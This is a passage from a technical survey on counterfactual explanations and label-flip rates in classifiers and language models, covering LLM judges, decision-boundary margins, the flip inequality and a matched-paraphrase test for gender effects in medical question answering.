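Suppose a model correctly labels the review "This comedy made me laugh from start to finish" as positive. Asked to make it negative, the model writes "This tragedy made me laugh from start to finish". A human judge considers this negative, so it counts towards the LFR. But the model may still label it positive because of the word "laugh", which would make the edit invalid.

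The opposite can also happen. Suppose the review of the tragedy is the original, and the model wrongly labels it positive. Asked for a negative version, the model replaces "laugh" with "yawn" and then labels the new version "negative". The edit is valid, but it adds nothing to the LFR because the true label was already negative.

The LFR formula also counts some of the judge's ordinary mistakes as flips. If nobody edited the texts, the LFR would equal the judge's error rate. Llama 3 8B, one of the judges in *Truth or Twist?*, scores only 51% on deciding how two sentences relate, so about half of the unedited pairs would count as flipped.

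### Which judges agree with people

Wang and colleagues tested which models can replace people as judges of the true label. Five models (Qwen 2.5 with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters, and Llama 3 with 8B and 70B) edited news articles with four possible topics, single-sentence film reviews with two possible labels, and sentence pairs with three. Each model used two prompting methods on each type of text, which produced 30 sets of edits. Fifteen models served as judges, seven for each generator (the model that wrote the edits), and 90 native English speakers labelled samples of 45 edits.

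A judge could be related to the generator in one of five ways:

- It could be the same model.
- It could come from the same family, as when Qwen 2.5 72B judges edits by Qwen 2.5 7B.
- It could be a distilled model, with the generator's size and architecture but extra training on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.
- It could be an independent model fine-tuned on the task. These judges were BERT and RoBERTa.
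- It could be an independent model without such training. These judges were Phi-4 14B and Mistral Large.

For each relationship, the researchers divided the number of times its judges came closest to the human flip rate by the number of times they came farthest from it. Independent judges without fine-tuning had the best ratio, at 2.17. The ratio was 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for fine-tuned ones.

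Even the best judge differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average. This figure seems to be based on whichever judge came closest for each set of edits, so a single judge chosen in advance would probably do worse. Judges mostly found fewer flips than people did in news articles and sentence pairs but more in film reviews, which rules out a simple correction. With one prompting method, Llama 3 70B judged that 85.6% of its own edited film reviews had flipped, while people judged that 42.2% had.

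However, the human labels are an uncertain standard. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators also judged that the label had flipped for every edited sentence pair in their samples, across all five generators and both methods. Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the annotators. This does not explain the whole gap, since even the closest judge differed from the human results by about 20 points on average for news and film reviews.

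The samples were also small, and with 45 texts, chance alone can easily move a rate of 70% by 13 points either way. The main comparison is between the human rate on these 45 texts and the judge's rate on a larger set, and this mismatch can affect how the judges rank. For one set of sentence pairs edited by Llama 3 8B, the flip rate with Mistral Large as judge was 38% on the larger set, farther from the human rate of 100% than any other judge's. On the 45 pairs that people read, its rate was 80%, which tied for closest.

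Similar flip rates don't show that a judge and a person agree about individual texts. If, of 45 texts, people say that texts 1 to 30 have flipped and a judge says that texts 16 to 45 have, both report a rate of 67%, but they agree on only 15 texts. The advice to use an independent judge without fine-tuning is reasonable, but this experiment supports it only modestly.

### Why an accurate classifier can be a poor judge

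BERT was more accurate than Phi-4 at sorting ordinary news articles by topic (95% versus 80%), but its flip rate for one set of news edits by Qwen 2.5 7B was much farther from the human rate. The flip rate was 35% when BERT judged the labels, 61% when Phi-4 did, and 80% when people did.

The accuracy scores come from normal articles, which usually have one clear topic, while an edited article may mix two. In one original article, the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson strikes out 14 batters to end his team's losing streak. To turn this into a business story, Llama 3 70B wrote that he "struck out 14 deals" and that the losing streak was in the stock market, but it kept the team names and the score. The distilled judge's written reasoning mentioned the conflict and expressed uncertainty, but its final label was business.

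This text may not have a true label. People who recognise Johnson may discount the business terms, while others may go by "stock market". Training on clean articles gives a classifier few examples of such conflicting signals, and its high score does not show how it will weigh them. Wang and colleagues also suspect that some judges are biased because they were trained on the same dataset or share a design with the generator.

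They also tested the judges' labels by training a new BERT model on 500 original texts and their edited versions. On ordinary news articles, the new model generally did best with labels from the fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa judges, even though these judges agreed poorly with people, possibly because their architectures are similar to the new model's. On the edited articles that people had labelled, the new model did worse than one trained without any edits, whichever judge supplied the labels. The researchers report that judges that agree more with people lead to better training, but these results suggest that the benefit is far from uniform.

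What judges know about an edit can also influence them. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, found that language models tend to agree with the label they are given even when it is wrong, though GPT-4 was less prone to this. A judge should therefore not see the intended label. *DISCO* (2022) took a similar precaution by showing human annotators the new sentence pairs without the originals.

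### Why a model must judge its own counterfactuals

A self-explanation is a claim about the model's own answers, so none of this advice about independent judges applies to it. If a model claims that it would answer "low risk" at a blood pressure of 110, the claim can be tested only by giving the model that blood pressure in a new session, not by asking whether a cardiologist agrees.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues make the same argument about human labels, which reflect people's ideas of what a model should do. If a model treats every review containing "laugh" as positive, a counterfactual that removes the word may be a good explanation even though no human reader would change the label.

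Using the same model to write and judge the edits is a weakness when the aim is to estimate the true label, because the model may repeat its own misreading. In a self-explanation, that misreading is part of the behaviour to be explained, so an independent judge would give the wrong result by correcting it.

### Why flip rates from different studies cannot be ranked

The table shows flip rates for film reviews edited by four versions or uses of Llama with 70B parameters. Each edit was meant to reverse the review's sentiment.

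| Study | Editing model | Texts | Whose label | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | Single sentences | The model's own | 94% |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | Whole reviews | The model's own | 82% |
| iFlip, by Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.3, with one plain request | Whole reviews | BERT's | 92% |
| *Truth or Twist?* | Llama 3, choosing key words first | Single sentences | People's | 42% |

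The prompts, texts and judges differ along with the models, and any of them could account for the gaps. These results therefore don't show that Llama 3.3 explains itself better than Llama 3.1 does, or about as well as it explains BERT.

The choice of edits alone can change the flip rate greatly. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) compares two older editing tools on the same film reviews. BAE, which searches for word changes that make a classifier mislabel the text, had a flip rate of 79.6%. CheckList, which makes generic changes such as swapping one name for another, had a flip rate of 2.6%. Both kept the texts very similar to the originals.

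Flip rates also depend on how many attempts a tool gets at each sentence. Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, used three tools to edit sentences from US central bank communications, which a classifier labelled as favouring tighter policy, looser policy or neither. Each tool produced up to five candidates per sentence, and the researchers kept the one that the classifier assigned most confidently to the target label. The tools succeeded for 34%, 51% and 74% of sentences. The researchers acknowledge that picking the best candidate raises all three rates. If every sentence had five independent tries with equal chances of success, the best tool's 74% would imply about 24% per try.

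The same effect makes models look less stable when the edits are paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos count a reply as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different label. With ten paraphrases, each with an independent 5% chance of flipping, the reported rate would be about 40%. Their averages also need care, because the 44.5% for the larger version of Llama Guard 3 gives equal weight to the flip rates for replies that it first scored as unsafe (50%), ambiguous (83.3%) and safe (0.25%), regardless of how many replies each group contains.

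Some studies count any change of label as a flip, while others require a particular new label. These standards can give different rates only when there are more than two possible labels. Suppose an edit garbles a text so badly that the model picks a label at random. With two labels, the edit has a 50% chance of success by either standard. With seven, it has an 86% chance of changing the label but only a 14% chance of producing the requested one. DISCO reports the two rates separately. iFlip revises an edit until it produces the requested label or reaches the revision limit, but its published flip rate formula counts any change.

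The number of labels does not determine the flip rate by itself. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three models edit texts in six languages to change the predictions of a multilingual version of BERT, and counted any change of label as a flip. The flip rates were 34% to 51% for sentence pairs with three possible labels and 73% to 92% for sentences with seven possible topics. The researchers attribute the lower rates for sentence pairs to the greater difficulty of working out how two sentences relate. Rates also varied by language. For the same sentence pairs, Llama 3.3 70B's edits had a flip rate of 51% in English and 34% in Swahili.

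Text length can raise or lower the flip rate. Changing one word may reverse the label of a single sentence but have little effect on a long review with a dozen other signs of approval. If the number of edits is unlimited, however, a longer text offers more places to make a change that flips the label. BAE's flip rate was 79.6% on whole film reviews, 25.0% on news articles and 74.4% on short sentence pairs, so the longest and shortest texts had similar rates. Because these texts differ in task as well as length, the figures cannot isolate the effect of either.

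Graded scores create a further problem because, on a six-point scale, a move from 4 to 5 counts as a failure just as much as a move from 1 to 6. Dev and colleagues found that four models were less consistent when scoring school essays on such a scale than when making yes-or-no decisions about harmful content. After a paraphrase that should have left the score unchanged, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only four of ten sampled essays.

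Even under identical conditions, a higher flip rate does not mean a better explanation. In the grid experiments, a model could reach nearly 100% by proposing far larger changes than necessary. Dobiczek and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given a few example sentences from each class, changed the classifier's label more often than any of their three specialised tools. They point out that such edits can be useful as new texts but don't help us understand the classifier.

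## What a flip says about the distance to the decision boundary

If lowering a patient's blood pressure from 135 to 128 changes a model's answer, the nearest counterfactual is at most 7 mmHg away. A flip sets an upper limit on the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. We learn much less from an edit that leaves the answer unchanged, because a different edit of the same size might have changed it. Flip rates are harder still to interpret, because they depend on both how far the edits move the model's scores and how close the inputs are to the decision boundary.

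### The flip inequality

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove how far an edit must move a model's scores to change its label. Their experiments use image classifiers, but the proof applies to any classifier that scores each label and picks the one with the highest score, including a language model that chooses between "high" and "low".

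Take a model that gives "high" a logit of 4 and "low" a logit of 3. Its logit margin, the gap between the chosen label and the runner-up, is 1. The proof has four steps:

1. An edit changes the logit of "high" by a and the logit of "low" by b, so the new logits are 4 + a and 3 + b.
2. The label can flip only if "low" catches up, which requires b − a ≥ 1. For a margin of m, the requirement is b − a ≥ m. With more than two labels this still holds, because any label that overtakes the original one started at least m behind it.
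3. The difference b − a is at most |a| + |b|, which is at most √2 × √(a² + b²). (Squaring the last two expressions and simplifying leaves 2|a||b| ≤ a² + b², which is true because (|a| − |b|)² is never negative.)
4. The logit displacement, D, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the logits, so √(a² + b²) is at most D.

A flip therefore implies that

m ≤ √2 × D.

No factor smaller than √2 would work. If "high" starts 1 above "low", and the edit lowers "high" by 0.5 and raises "low" by 0.5, the two are tied. D is then about 0.71, and √2 × D is exactly 1, the same as the original gap.

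The inequality can rule out a flip but cannot guarantee one. An edit that raises both logits by 3 has a displacement of 4.2, yet leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The size and direction of the change in the gap between the two logits predict flips better than D alone.

Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to certify that a set of mild edits will not change an image's label, without applying the edits to that image. They used six edits: a rotation by two degrees, slight changes in brightness and contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. For each of 1,000 unlabelled images, they measured the largest displacement that any of the six caused and multiplied it by √2. They then chose a threshold that about 95% of these values did not exceed, and certified any new image whose margin was above the threshold. If the new images come from the same source, the chance that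 an image is certified and still flips is at most 5%.

In 84 runs, this chance never exceeded 0.3%. But the method certified only 23% of images on average, and for convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, it certified only 1.2% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. Many of the uncertified images did not flip either. The threshold excludes them because it has to allow for images that move unusually far.

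### Different margins with the same flip rate

Suppose that there are two labels, and that a set of edits shifts the gap between their scores by amounts that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. The label flips when a shift more than cancels the margin, so

flip rate = Φ(−m / s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The flip rate depends only on the ratio of the margin to the typical shift.

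A model with a margin of 0.5 gives its chosen label a probability of 62%. If the edits shift the gap with a standard deviation of 0.5, the label flips 15.9% of the time. With a margin of 2, the chosen label has a probability of 88%, but the flip rate is also 15.9% if the standard deviation is 2. The edits can also favour one direction, as counterfactual edits should, which gives a third way to reach the same rate:

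| Margin | Average shift in the gap | Standard deviation of the shift | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 15.9% |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 15.9% |

A flip rate averaged over many inputs is even less specific. If 32% of the inputs are almost exactly tied and flip half the time, and the rest never flip, the overall rate is again about 16%.

Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, derive a formula of this kind for a system that protects private data. In this system, k models vote on a label, and the system adds random noise to the vote counts to hide the influence of any one person's data. If all k models agree and there are two possible labels, the noise changes the winner with probability

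1 − Φ(k / (√2 × σ)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each count. With 150 models and a σ of 50, the probability is 1.7%. It is the same with 300 models and a σ of 100, although the winning margin is twice as large. The designers of this system choose σ, so they can work back from the flip rate to the margin. A researcher who paraphrases a prompt doesn't know how far the paraphrases will move the scores without measuring it.

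The same ambiguity affects SCEs. Qwen 2.5 72B's 94% flip rate on film reviews doesn't show that the reviews were near the model's decision boundary, because its edits may have changed the scores by a large amount.

### Measuring the margin, the shift and the noise

A researcher who can see a model's probabilities can calculate the margin as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two highest. Probabilities of 73% and 27% give a margin of about 1. If a closed model returns only its answer, the researcher can estimate the margin by running the same input many times at a temperature of 1. A model that answers "high" in 73 of 100 runs has a margin of about 1. But if it answers "high" all 100 times, the researcher learns only that the margin is probably above 3.5.

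*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely margins and flips are related in language models. The researchers tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4B to 32B parameters, on seven kinds of task in French, from rating reviews to school and university maths. They edited the questions by removing apostrophes or accents, or by adding keyboard typos. Each question had a lightly edited version and a second version with further edits added to the first.

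For each model, the researchers sorted the questions it had first answered correctly into four equal groups by the gap between the probabilities of its top two answers. If the gap made no difference, each group would account for about 25% of the correct answers that became incorrect. The group with the smallest gaps accounted for 63% to 97% of them, depending on the model and the amount of editing.

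Heavier edits also flipped more answers in all six models, changing 4.5% to 11.5% of them, compared with 3.2% to 7.7% for light edits. In five of the six, heavier edits spread the harmful flips more widely beyond the group with the smallest gaps, as one would expect if larger shifts can overcome larger gaps. Changes in accuracy can greatly understate how many answers flipped. Light edits changed 3.2% of Qwen3-32B's answers but lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, because nearly as many answers became correct as became incorrect.

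Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, measured the shift as well as the margin. They rewrote 500 multiple-choice exam questions in six ways and tried to predict which rewrites would make Qwen3-32B or Gemma 4 31B miss a question it had previously answered correctly. About 8% of the rewrites caused such an error for Qwen and 7% for Gemma.

They scored their predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen harmful rewrite a higher risk than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the predictor tends to give harmless rewrites the higher risk.

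| Basis for the prediction | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the original question | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| Margin, size of the internal shift, and its growth between two layers | 0.953 | 0.910 |

The internal shift is the difference between the model's internal state (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) after reading the original question and after reading the rewrite. For 92 questions, Qwen got some rewrites right and others wrong. The original margin is the same for every rewrite of a question, so it cannot explain why Qwen got only some of them right. Hu and colleagues compared pairs of harmful and harmless rewrites of the same question. The harmful rewrite had the larger initial shift in 68% of pairs and the larger growth in 78%.

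The figures in the table may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the layers using results on the same questions. On rewrites of a different set of questions, Qwen's margin alone had an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.926 for all three measurements together, but only 15 of those rewrites caused failures. Some rewrites may also have changed the task itself. A partial audit rejected every example checked from three of the six kinds of rewrite, although the predictions were about as good for the rewrites that passed.

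The direction of a change in the model's internal state matters as well as its size. For 72 harmful rewrites, Hu and colleagues moved Qwen's internal state halfway back towards its state for the original question. This restored the correct answer 51% of the time, compared with 3% for random moves of the same size.

The answer can also change without any edit. At a temperature of 1, a model with a margin of 1 gives different answers in two runs on the same input 39% of the time. Even a model that always picks the most likely token can change its answer if the numerical precision changes. According to *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a typical change in precision moves each logit by about 0.026, so it can change the chosen token only when the top two are nearly tied. Researchers therefore need to run both the original and the edited input more than once before attributing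 a flip to the edit.

### Whether stable answers are more often correct

An answer seems more trustworthy if it stays the same after small changes to the input. Kalita and Singh tested this with a consistency score that combines how often the six mild edits leave an image's label unchanged with how little they change the classifier's confidence. They compared this score with plain confidence, the probability of the top label on the unedited image.

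On clean images, confidence separated correct labels from errors better than the consistency score did. Their average AUROCs across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset were 0.876 and 0.819, respectively. The share of edits that kept the label alone had an AUROC of 0.700. The consistency score was also 8 to 15 times slower to compute, because the classifier had to process every image seven times.

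The flip inequality helps explain this result. Most images that flip have small margins, and confidence already reflects the margin, so consistency could add information only if, among images with the same margin, the edits moved the scores of wrongly labelled images farther. To check this, Kalita and Singh sorted the images into ten groups by margin and used displacement to identify the errors within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely better than chance. This is compatible with the results from Hu and colleagues, who were predicting whether an answer would flip, which must depend on how far the scores move, rather than whether the original answer was wrong.

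Consistency was more useful when something had distorted the classifier's confidence. On images with added noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. However, for a predictor trained on other kinds of damage, such as blur, adding consistency hardly improved results on noisy images.

The largest advantage came with adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to produce a wrong label. Kalita and Singh let an attack change each pixel by at most 2/255 of the full brightness range. The consistency score distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. Confidence did worse than chance because the attack made the classifiers very sure of the wrong labels. Such an image has a large margin but is so close to the decision boundary that a slight blur or compression may undo the attack.

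An attacker who knows about the test can avoid it. When the researchers allowed changes of up to 4/255 and designed the attack to produce stable labels too, the consistency score's AUROC fell to 0.09. But this attack changed the label only 6% of the time, compared with 98% for an attack that ignored stability. They tried only one attack of this kind, and a better one might change the label more often while still avoiding the test.

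Stable labels can also be wrong. On retinal scans, several classifiers were only 57% to 66% accurate but kept their labels under more than 90% of the edits, partly because some diseases were rare in the training data and the classifiers consistently mistook them for more common conditions. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a model that answers questions about medical images. Rewording flipped 74% of the model's predictions, yet it was 78.7% accurate.

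### Distance in scores and distance in inputs

A margin measures distance in the model's scores, whereas a person who asks for a counterfactual usually wants to know how much the input would have to change. Suppose two models switch from "high risk" to "low risk" when blood pressure falls just below 129. The gap between the two scores changes by 0.1 per mmHg in model A and by 0.5 in model B. At a reading of 135, the margin is about 0.65 in A and 3.25 in B, although the patient is equally far from the boundary in both.

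The scale of the logits can also differ between models. Doubling every logit doubles the margin but doesn't move the decision boundary. Yu and colleagues found that the models' probabilities best matched their accuracy at a temperature of 0.82 for Qwen3-32B and 2.38 for Gemma 3 27B. Dividing by these temperatures turns a margin of 1 into about 1.2 for Qwen and 0.4 for Gemma, so the same raw margin represents much more certainty in Qwen.

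The size of an edit doesn't show how far it moves the scores. When Kalita and Singh made CIFAR-10 images 10% brighter, the pixel values changed about twice as much as they did under JPEG compression. But predictions flipped 2.8% of the time for the brighter images and 21.7% of the time for the compressed ones.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measured distance in the input directly. They define a flip point as an input for which two labels have equal scores and no other label scores higher. The closest flip point to an input x is the z that solves

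minimise d(x, z), subject to p₁(z) = p₂(z) ≥ every other label's probability,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the original label and the alternative. They look for a tie because, when features can take any value, there may be no nearest input with the other label. It is always possible to move slightly closer to the boundary, much like the endless series of ever closer worlds that Lewis allowed for. With whole-number blood pressures the problem is reversed, since there may be no exact tie.

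The experiments used a small network that classified photographs as ships or planes, with each image reduced to 200 numbers. An optimiser started from each image and searched for the closest flip point. It could not guarantee finding the closest one, but different optimisers nearly always found the same point.

A common shortcut is to estimate the distance by dividing the gap between the scores by the rate at which the gap changes near the input. This is exact if the boundary is straight and the slope is constant. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network, the estimate was about half the true distance for images very close to the boundary, and a twentieth or less for some others. Using the slope only to choose a direction, then searching in that direction for an actual flip, worked much better, giving a distance that was on average 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. For 7% of images,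 however, the search reached impossible pixel values before finding a flip.

For one image, a standard adversarial attack produced an image with the other label at a distance of 0.494, while the closest flip point was at 0.178. The label changed long before the end of the straight line from the original image to the attacked one, so checking points along that line would have given a smaller edit.

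For language models that write whole responses, *Decision Potential Surface* proposes a way to estimate how close a prompt is to a decision boundary. The method samples K responses, takes the two most likely, and squares the difference between their log-probabilities. A value of 0 means the two responses are equally likely, so the prompt lies on the boundary.

The estimates improve slowly with more samples. In tests on a Llama model with 1B parameters, estimates from 10,000 samples were less than 64 from an estimate based on 20,000 samples about 90% of the time. An error of 64 could make an exact tie look like a difference of 8 in log-probability, with one response about 3,000 times as likely as the other. If the answer is a single token, the value can be calculated directly from the model's probabilities, without sampling. In both cases, the method measures distance in scores and cannot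 show which words would have to change.

### When a nearby flip is an isolated patch

Suppose a model rates the patient as high-risk at every blood pressure from 129 up except 133, which it rates as low-risk. The nearest counterfactual for a reading of 135 is then 133. This explanation is valid and minimal, but a clinician would probably wrongly conclude from it that 132 and 130 are also low-risk. The main boundary is still between 128 and 129.

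Zhao and colleagues mapped the labels that models gave to points with two numerical features. Their maps suggest that such patches may be common when a language model learns a task from labelled examples in its prompt. Adding examples generally made the models more accurate on new points but did not make the boundary smooth. Llama 2 7B's map was still fragmented with 256 examples. Larger models were also usually more accurate, but their boundaries were not consistently smoother. High accuracy therefore doesn't rule out isolated patches close to an input.

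Some patches may result from near ties. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the precision of Llama 2 7B's weights from 8 bits to 4, labels changed mainly where the model had given both classes a probability of about 50%. Random variation in GPT-4o's answers may also have added some isolated points to its map. Repeating the query would show whether a patch is stable, and checking neighbouring inputs would show how large it is.

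Further training can smooth the boundary. Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 artificial classification tasks, and its boundaries became smoother on tasks it had not seen. In another experiment, training Llama 3 8B only on tasks with a straight boundary also helped on tasks with curved boundaries and on tasks with three or four classes. But training it on only the 128 examples from a single prompt left the boundary irregular. Adding labelled examples to the prompt at the points where the model was least certain smoothed the boundary more than adding random ones.

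Most of these experiments used pairs of numbers with labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", so the model could rely only on the examples. Llama 3.3 70B's answers stayed fairly stable when Mayne and colleagues reworded their income question, which suggests that familiar questions may produce more regular boundaries. Zhao and colleagues also drew maps for real text, but they converted each text into two coordinates and gave the model only those, so these maps cannot show whether small changes in wording lead into isolated patches.

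### Average sensitivity and the nearest edit

The flip rate under random edits can be low even when the decision boundary is very close. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to change one word in a film review, and only one of them changes the model's label. The flip rate for random one-word edits is then 0.1%, but the nearest counterfactual is one word away.

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) formalizes the difference. Average-case robustness is the probability that the label stays the same when random noise changes the input. An input is adversarially robust when this probability is exactly 1 within a given distance, since an attacker needs only one input with a different label. In the example, the review's average-case robustness to one-word edits is 99.9%, but it is not adversarially robust to them.

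The difference tends to grow with the number of features. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, notes that the best image classifiers of the time were vulnerable to carefully chosen changes but fairly robust to random noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that for a typical linear classifier with d features, random noise must be about √d times as large as the distance to the boundary before it is likely to change the label. This is because most of a random step in d dimensions goes in directions other than towards the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 features, the noise would have to be about 55 times as large as the distance to the boundary. The result extends to classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat near the input, but not directly to text, where edits replace whole words.

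With a flat boundary and noise of a known size, a flip rate can locate the boundary after all. If the boundary is at a distance r, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every direction, then

flip rate = Φ(−r / σ).

If the boundary were flat and the noise Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a flip rate of 1% would mean that the boundary is 2.33σ away. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares image classifiers with this simple model. It maps a slice of the inputs around one image, where the boundary looks nearly flat and the errors from random noise and from an attack lie in the same region. The error rate under noise measures the volume of that region, and an attack tests whether any part of it is close to the image.

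Paraphrases and typos have no common scale, and the decision boundary may be irregular, so how often these edits flip a label doesn't reliably show how far an input is from the boundary. The nearest region with a different label can be an isolated patch so small that random edits almost never land in it.

A model that proposes a minimal counterfactual has to find a rare edit that flips the prediction, so a low flip rate under random rewording is not evidence against its proposal.

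## Telling sensitivity to one factor from sensitivity to any rewording

Suppose a model changes its diagnosis when we change the patient in a description from a man to a woman. If the difference persists when we repeat both runs, it confirms a counterfactual about this one description, but it does not show that the model is especially sensitive to gender. Replacing "somewhat painful" with "fairly painful" might also have changed the diagnosis.

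Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how often this happens. They took 919 exam questions about diagnosis from the MedQA collection, leaving out those in which the patient's gender mattered medically. For two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, they recorded how often the answer changed when they swapped all the gendered words in a question, and how often it changed when GPT-5.2 instead paraphrased one sentence of the original.

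| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.9% (about 137) | 14.1% (about 130) | 0.272 |
| 70B | 7.4% (about 68) | 6.0% (about 55) | 0.038 |

For the 8B model, the difference is about seven questions and is not statistically significant. Anyone who saw the 14.9% without the 14.1% would probably have concluded that the model was strongly biased by gender. The 70B model changed its answers less often under both edits, but the gender swap changed slightly more answers than the other edit did, and that difference was statistically significant.

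A hospital should worry about a model that changes one answer in seven when the patient's gender is swapped, whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause, because removing gender from the records would do little good if any rewording changes about as many answers.

### Why every edit is a compound treatment

Changing a patient's gender in a prompt requires changing words. A researcher might replace "male" with "female", change the pronouns, or change the first name. Each edit introduces different tokens, which may have appeared in different contexts in the model's training data.

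Studies of cause and effect often assume that all versions of a treatment have the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. If it fails, the question "What is the effect of gender on the model's answer?" has no single answer. Yang and colleagues argue that it fails for prompts, and they describe every prompt edit as a compound treatment, which combines the intended change with the wording that expresses it.

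Yang and colleagues estimate how much effect rewording has by itself, then test whether the targeted edit has a larger effect. Researchers could instead try many wordings and check that they all have about the same effect.

### A matched paraphrase, a paired comparison and a test

Their method has five steps:

1. Edit the factor of interest, and calculate what share of the tokens changed.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original text, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share of tokens.
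3. Run the model under test on the original, the edited version and the paraphrase.
4. For each case, measure how far the edit and the paraphrase each moved the answer, and subtract the second figure from the first.
5. Test whether the average difference is further above zero than chance would explain.

In one description, a 28-year-old woman says her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changes one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

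The matching in step 2 is important because larger paraphrases flip more answers. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked whether patients could manage at home, its flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%. A heavy paraphrase could therefore hide a real effect of a one-word edit, and a light one could exaggerate the effect of an extensive edit.

Pairing the results by case also keeps differences between cases from being mistaken for an effect of the changed factor. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and three other recent models judge versions of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In one part of the study, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The difference shrank to about 0.01 when the researchers compared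 versions of the same application, because the Black names had happened to appear on weaker applications.

Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap to test a difference in flip rates. They draw 919 questions at random from the original 919, allowing repeats and keeping each question's two results together. They then calculate the difference in flip rates, and repeat the whole process 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of samples in which the gender swap changed no more answers than the paraphrase. For the 8B model this was 27%, which is too high to rule out chance.

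However, the two edits may still have different effects. A p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to +3 points. This range includes the 70B model's excess of 1.4 points, so the two models may not differ in this respect.

Yang and colleagues also checked that the method can detect an obvious effect. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B whether a patient was male, then swapped the patient's gender. The swap changed 87% of the 8B model's answers and 96% of the 70B model's, at least 84 percentage points more than the paraphrase did. Making the patient one year older had almost no effect on the answers. These checks show that the method works in extreme cases, but they don't show how well it detects small effects.

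### Most of a medical result disappears

The researchers then returned to MedPerturb, a medical benchmark whose creators had reported that changes in gender and writing style influence language models more than human experts. It has 100 patient descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B had to decide for each patient whether to recommend managing at home, visiting a clinic or emergency department, and using resources such as lab tests. Yang and colleagues used the benchmark's four kinds of edit:

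- swapping the patient's gender
- removing all signs of gender
- adding uncertainty, with phrases such as "I think"
- adding expressive language, such as "really" and exclamations

Combining two models, three questions, four edits and five measures of change gave 120 tests. That many tests would produce some false positives at the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researchers lowered it to about 0.004. Only five tests met this threshold, all for the expressive-language edit on the 8B model and none for either gender edit. The expressive-language edit changed that model's answer about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than the matched paraphrase did.

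With only 100 descriptions, these tests could easily miss a modest effect. The 8B model also recommended using resources for 99 of the 100 original descriptions, so few of its answers were likely to flip under any mild edit.

The matching worked well for the gender edits, where 98% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target. It often failed for the style edits, which typically rewrote more than half of a description. Every paraphrase that missed its target changed too few tokens. These misses made the baseline too easy to beat, so they can't explain why most style effects failed the test, but they may have exaggerated the effect of expressive language.

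Many more of the style effects were significant when Yang and colleagues used a different baseline, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" instead of paraphrasing. This comparison is less fair, because one extra sentence changes far fewer tokens than the style edits do. The effects of the gender edits were not significant against this baseline either.

### What a flip rate misses

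An edit that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 doesn't count toward the flip rate, because the answer is still "yes". That edit changes the probability five times as much as one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49, which counts as a full flip.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Let P be the model's probabilities for the possible answers to the original text, Q its probabilities for the edited text, and M the average of the two. The calculation starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

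KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂(P(k) / M(k)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers k. Each term compares an answer's probability under P with its probability under M, on a logarithmic scale, and gives more weight to answers that are likely under P. The JSD is the average of this quantity for P and for Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

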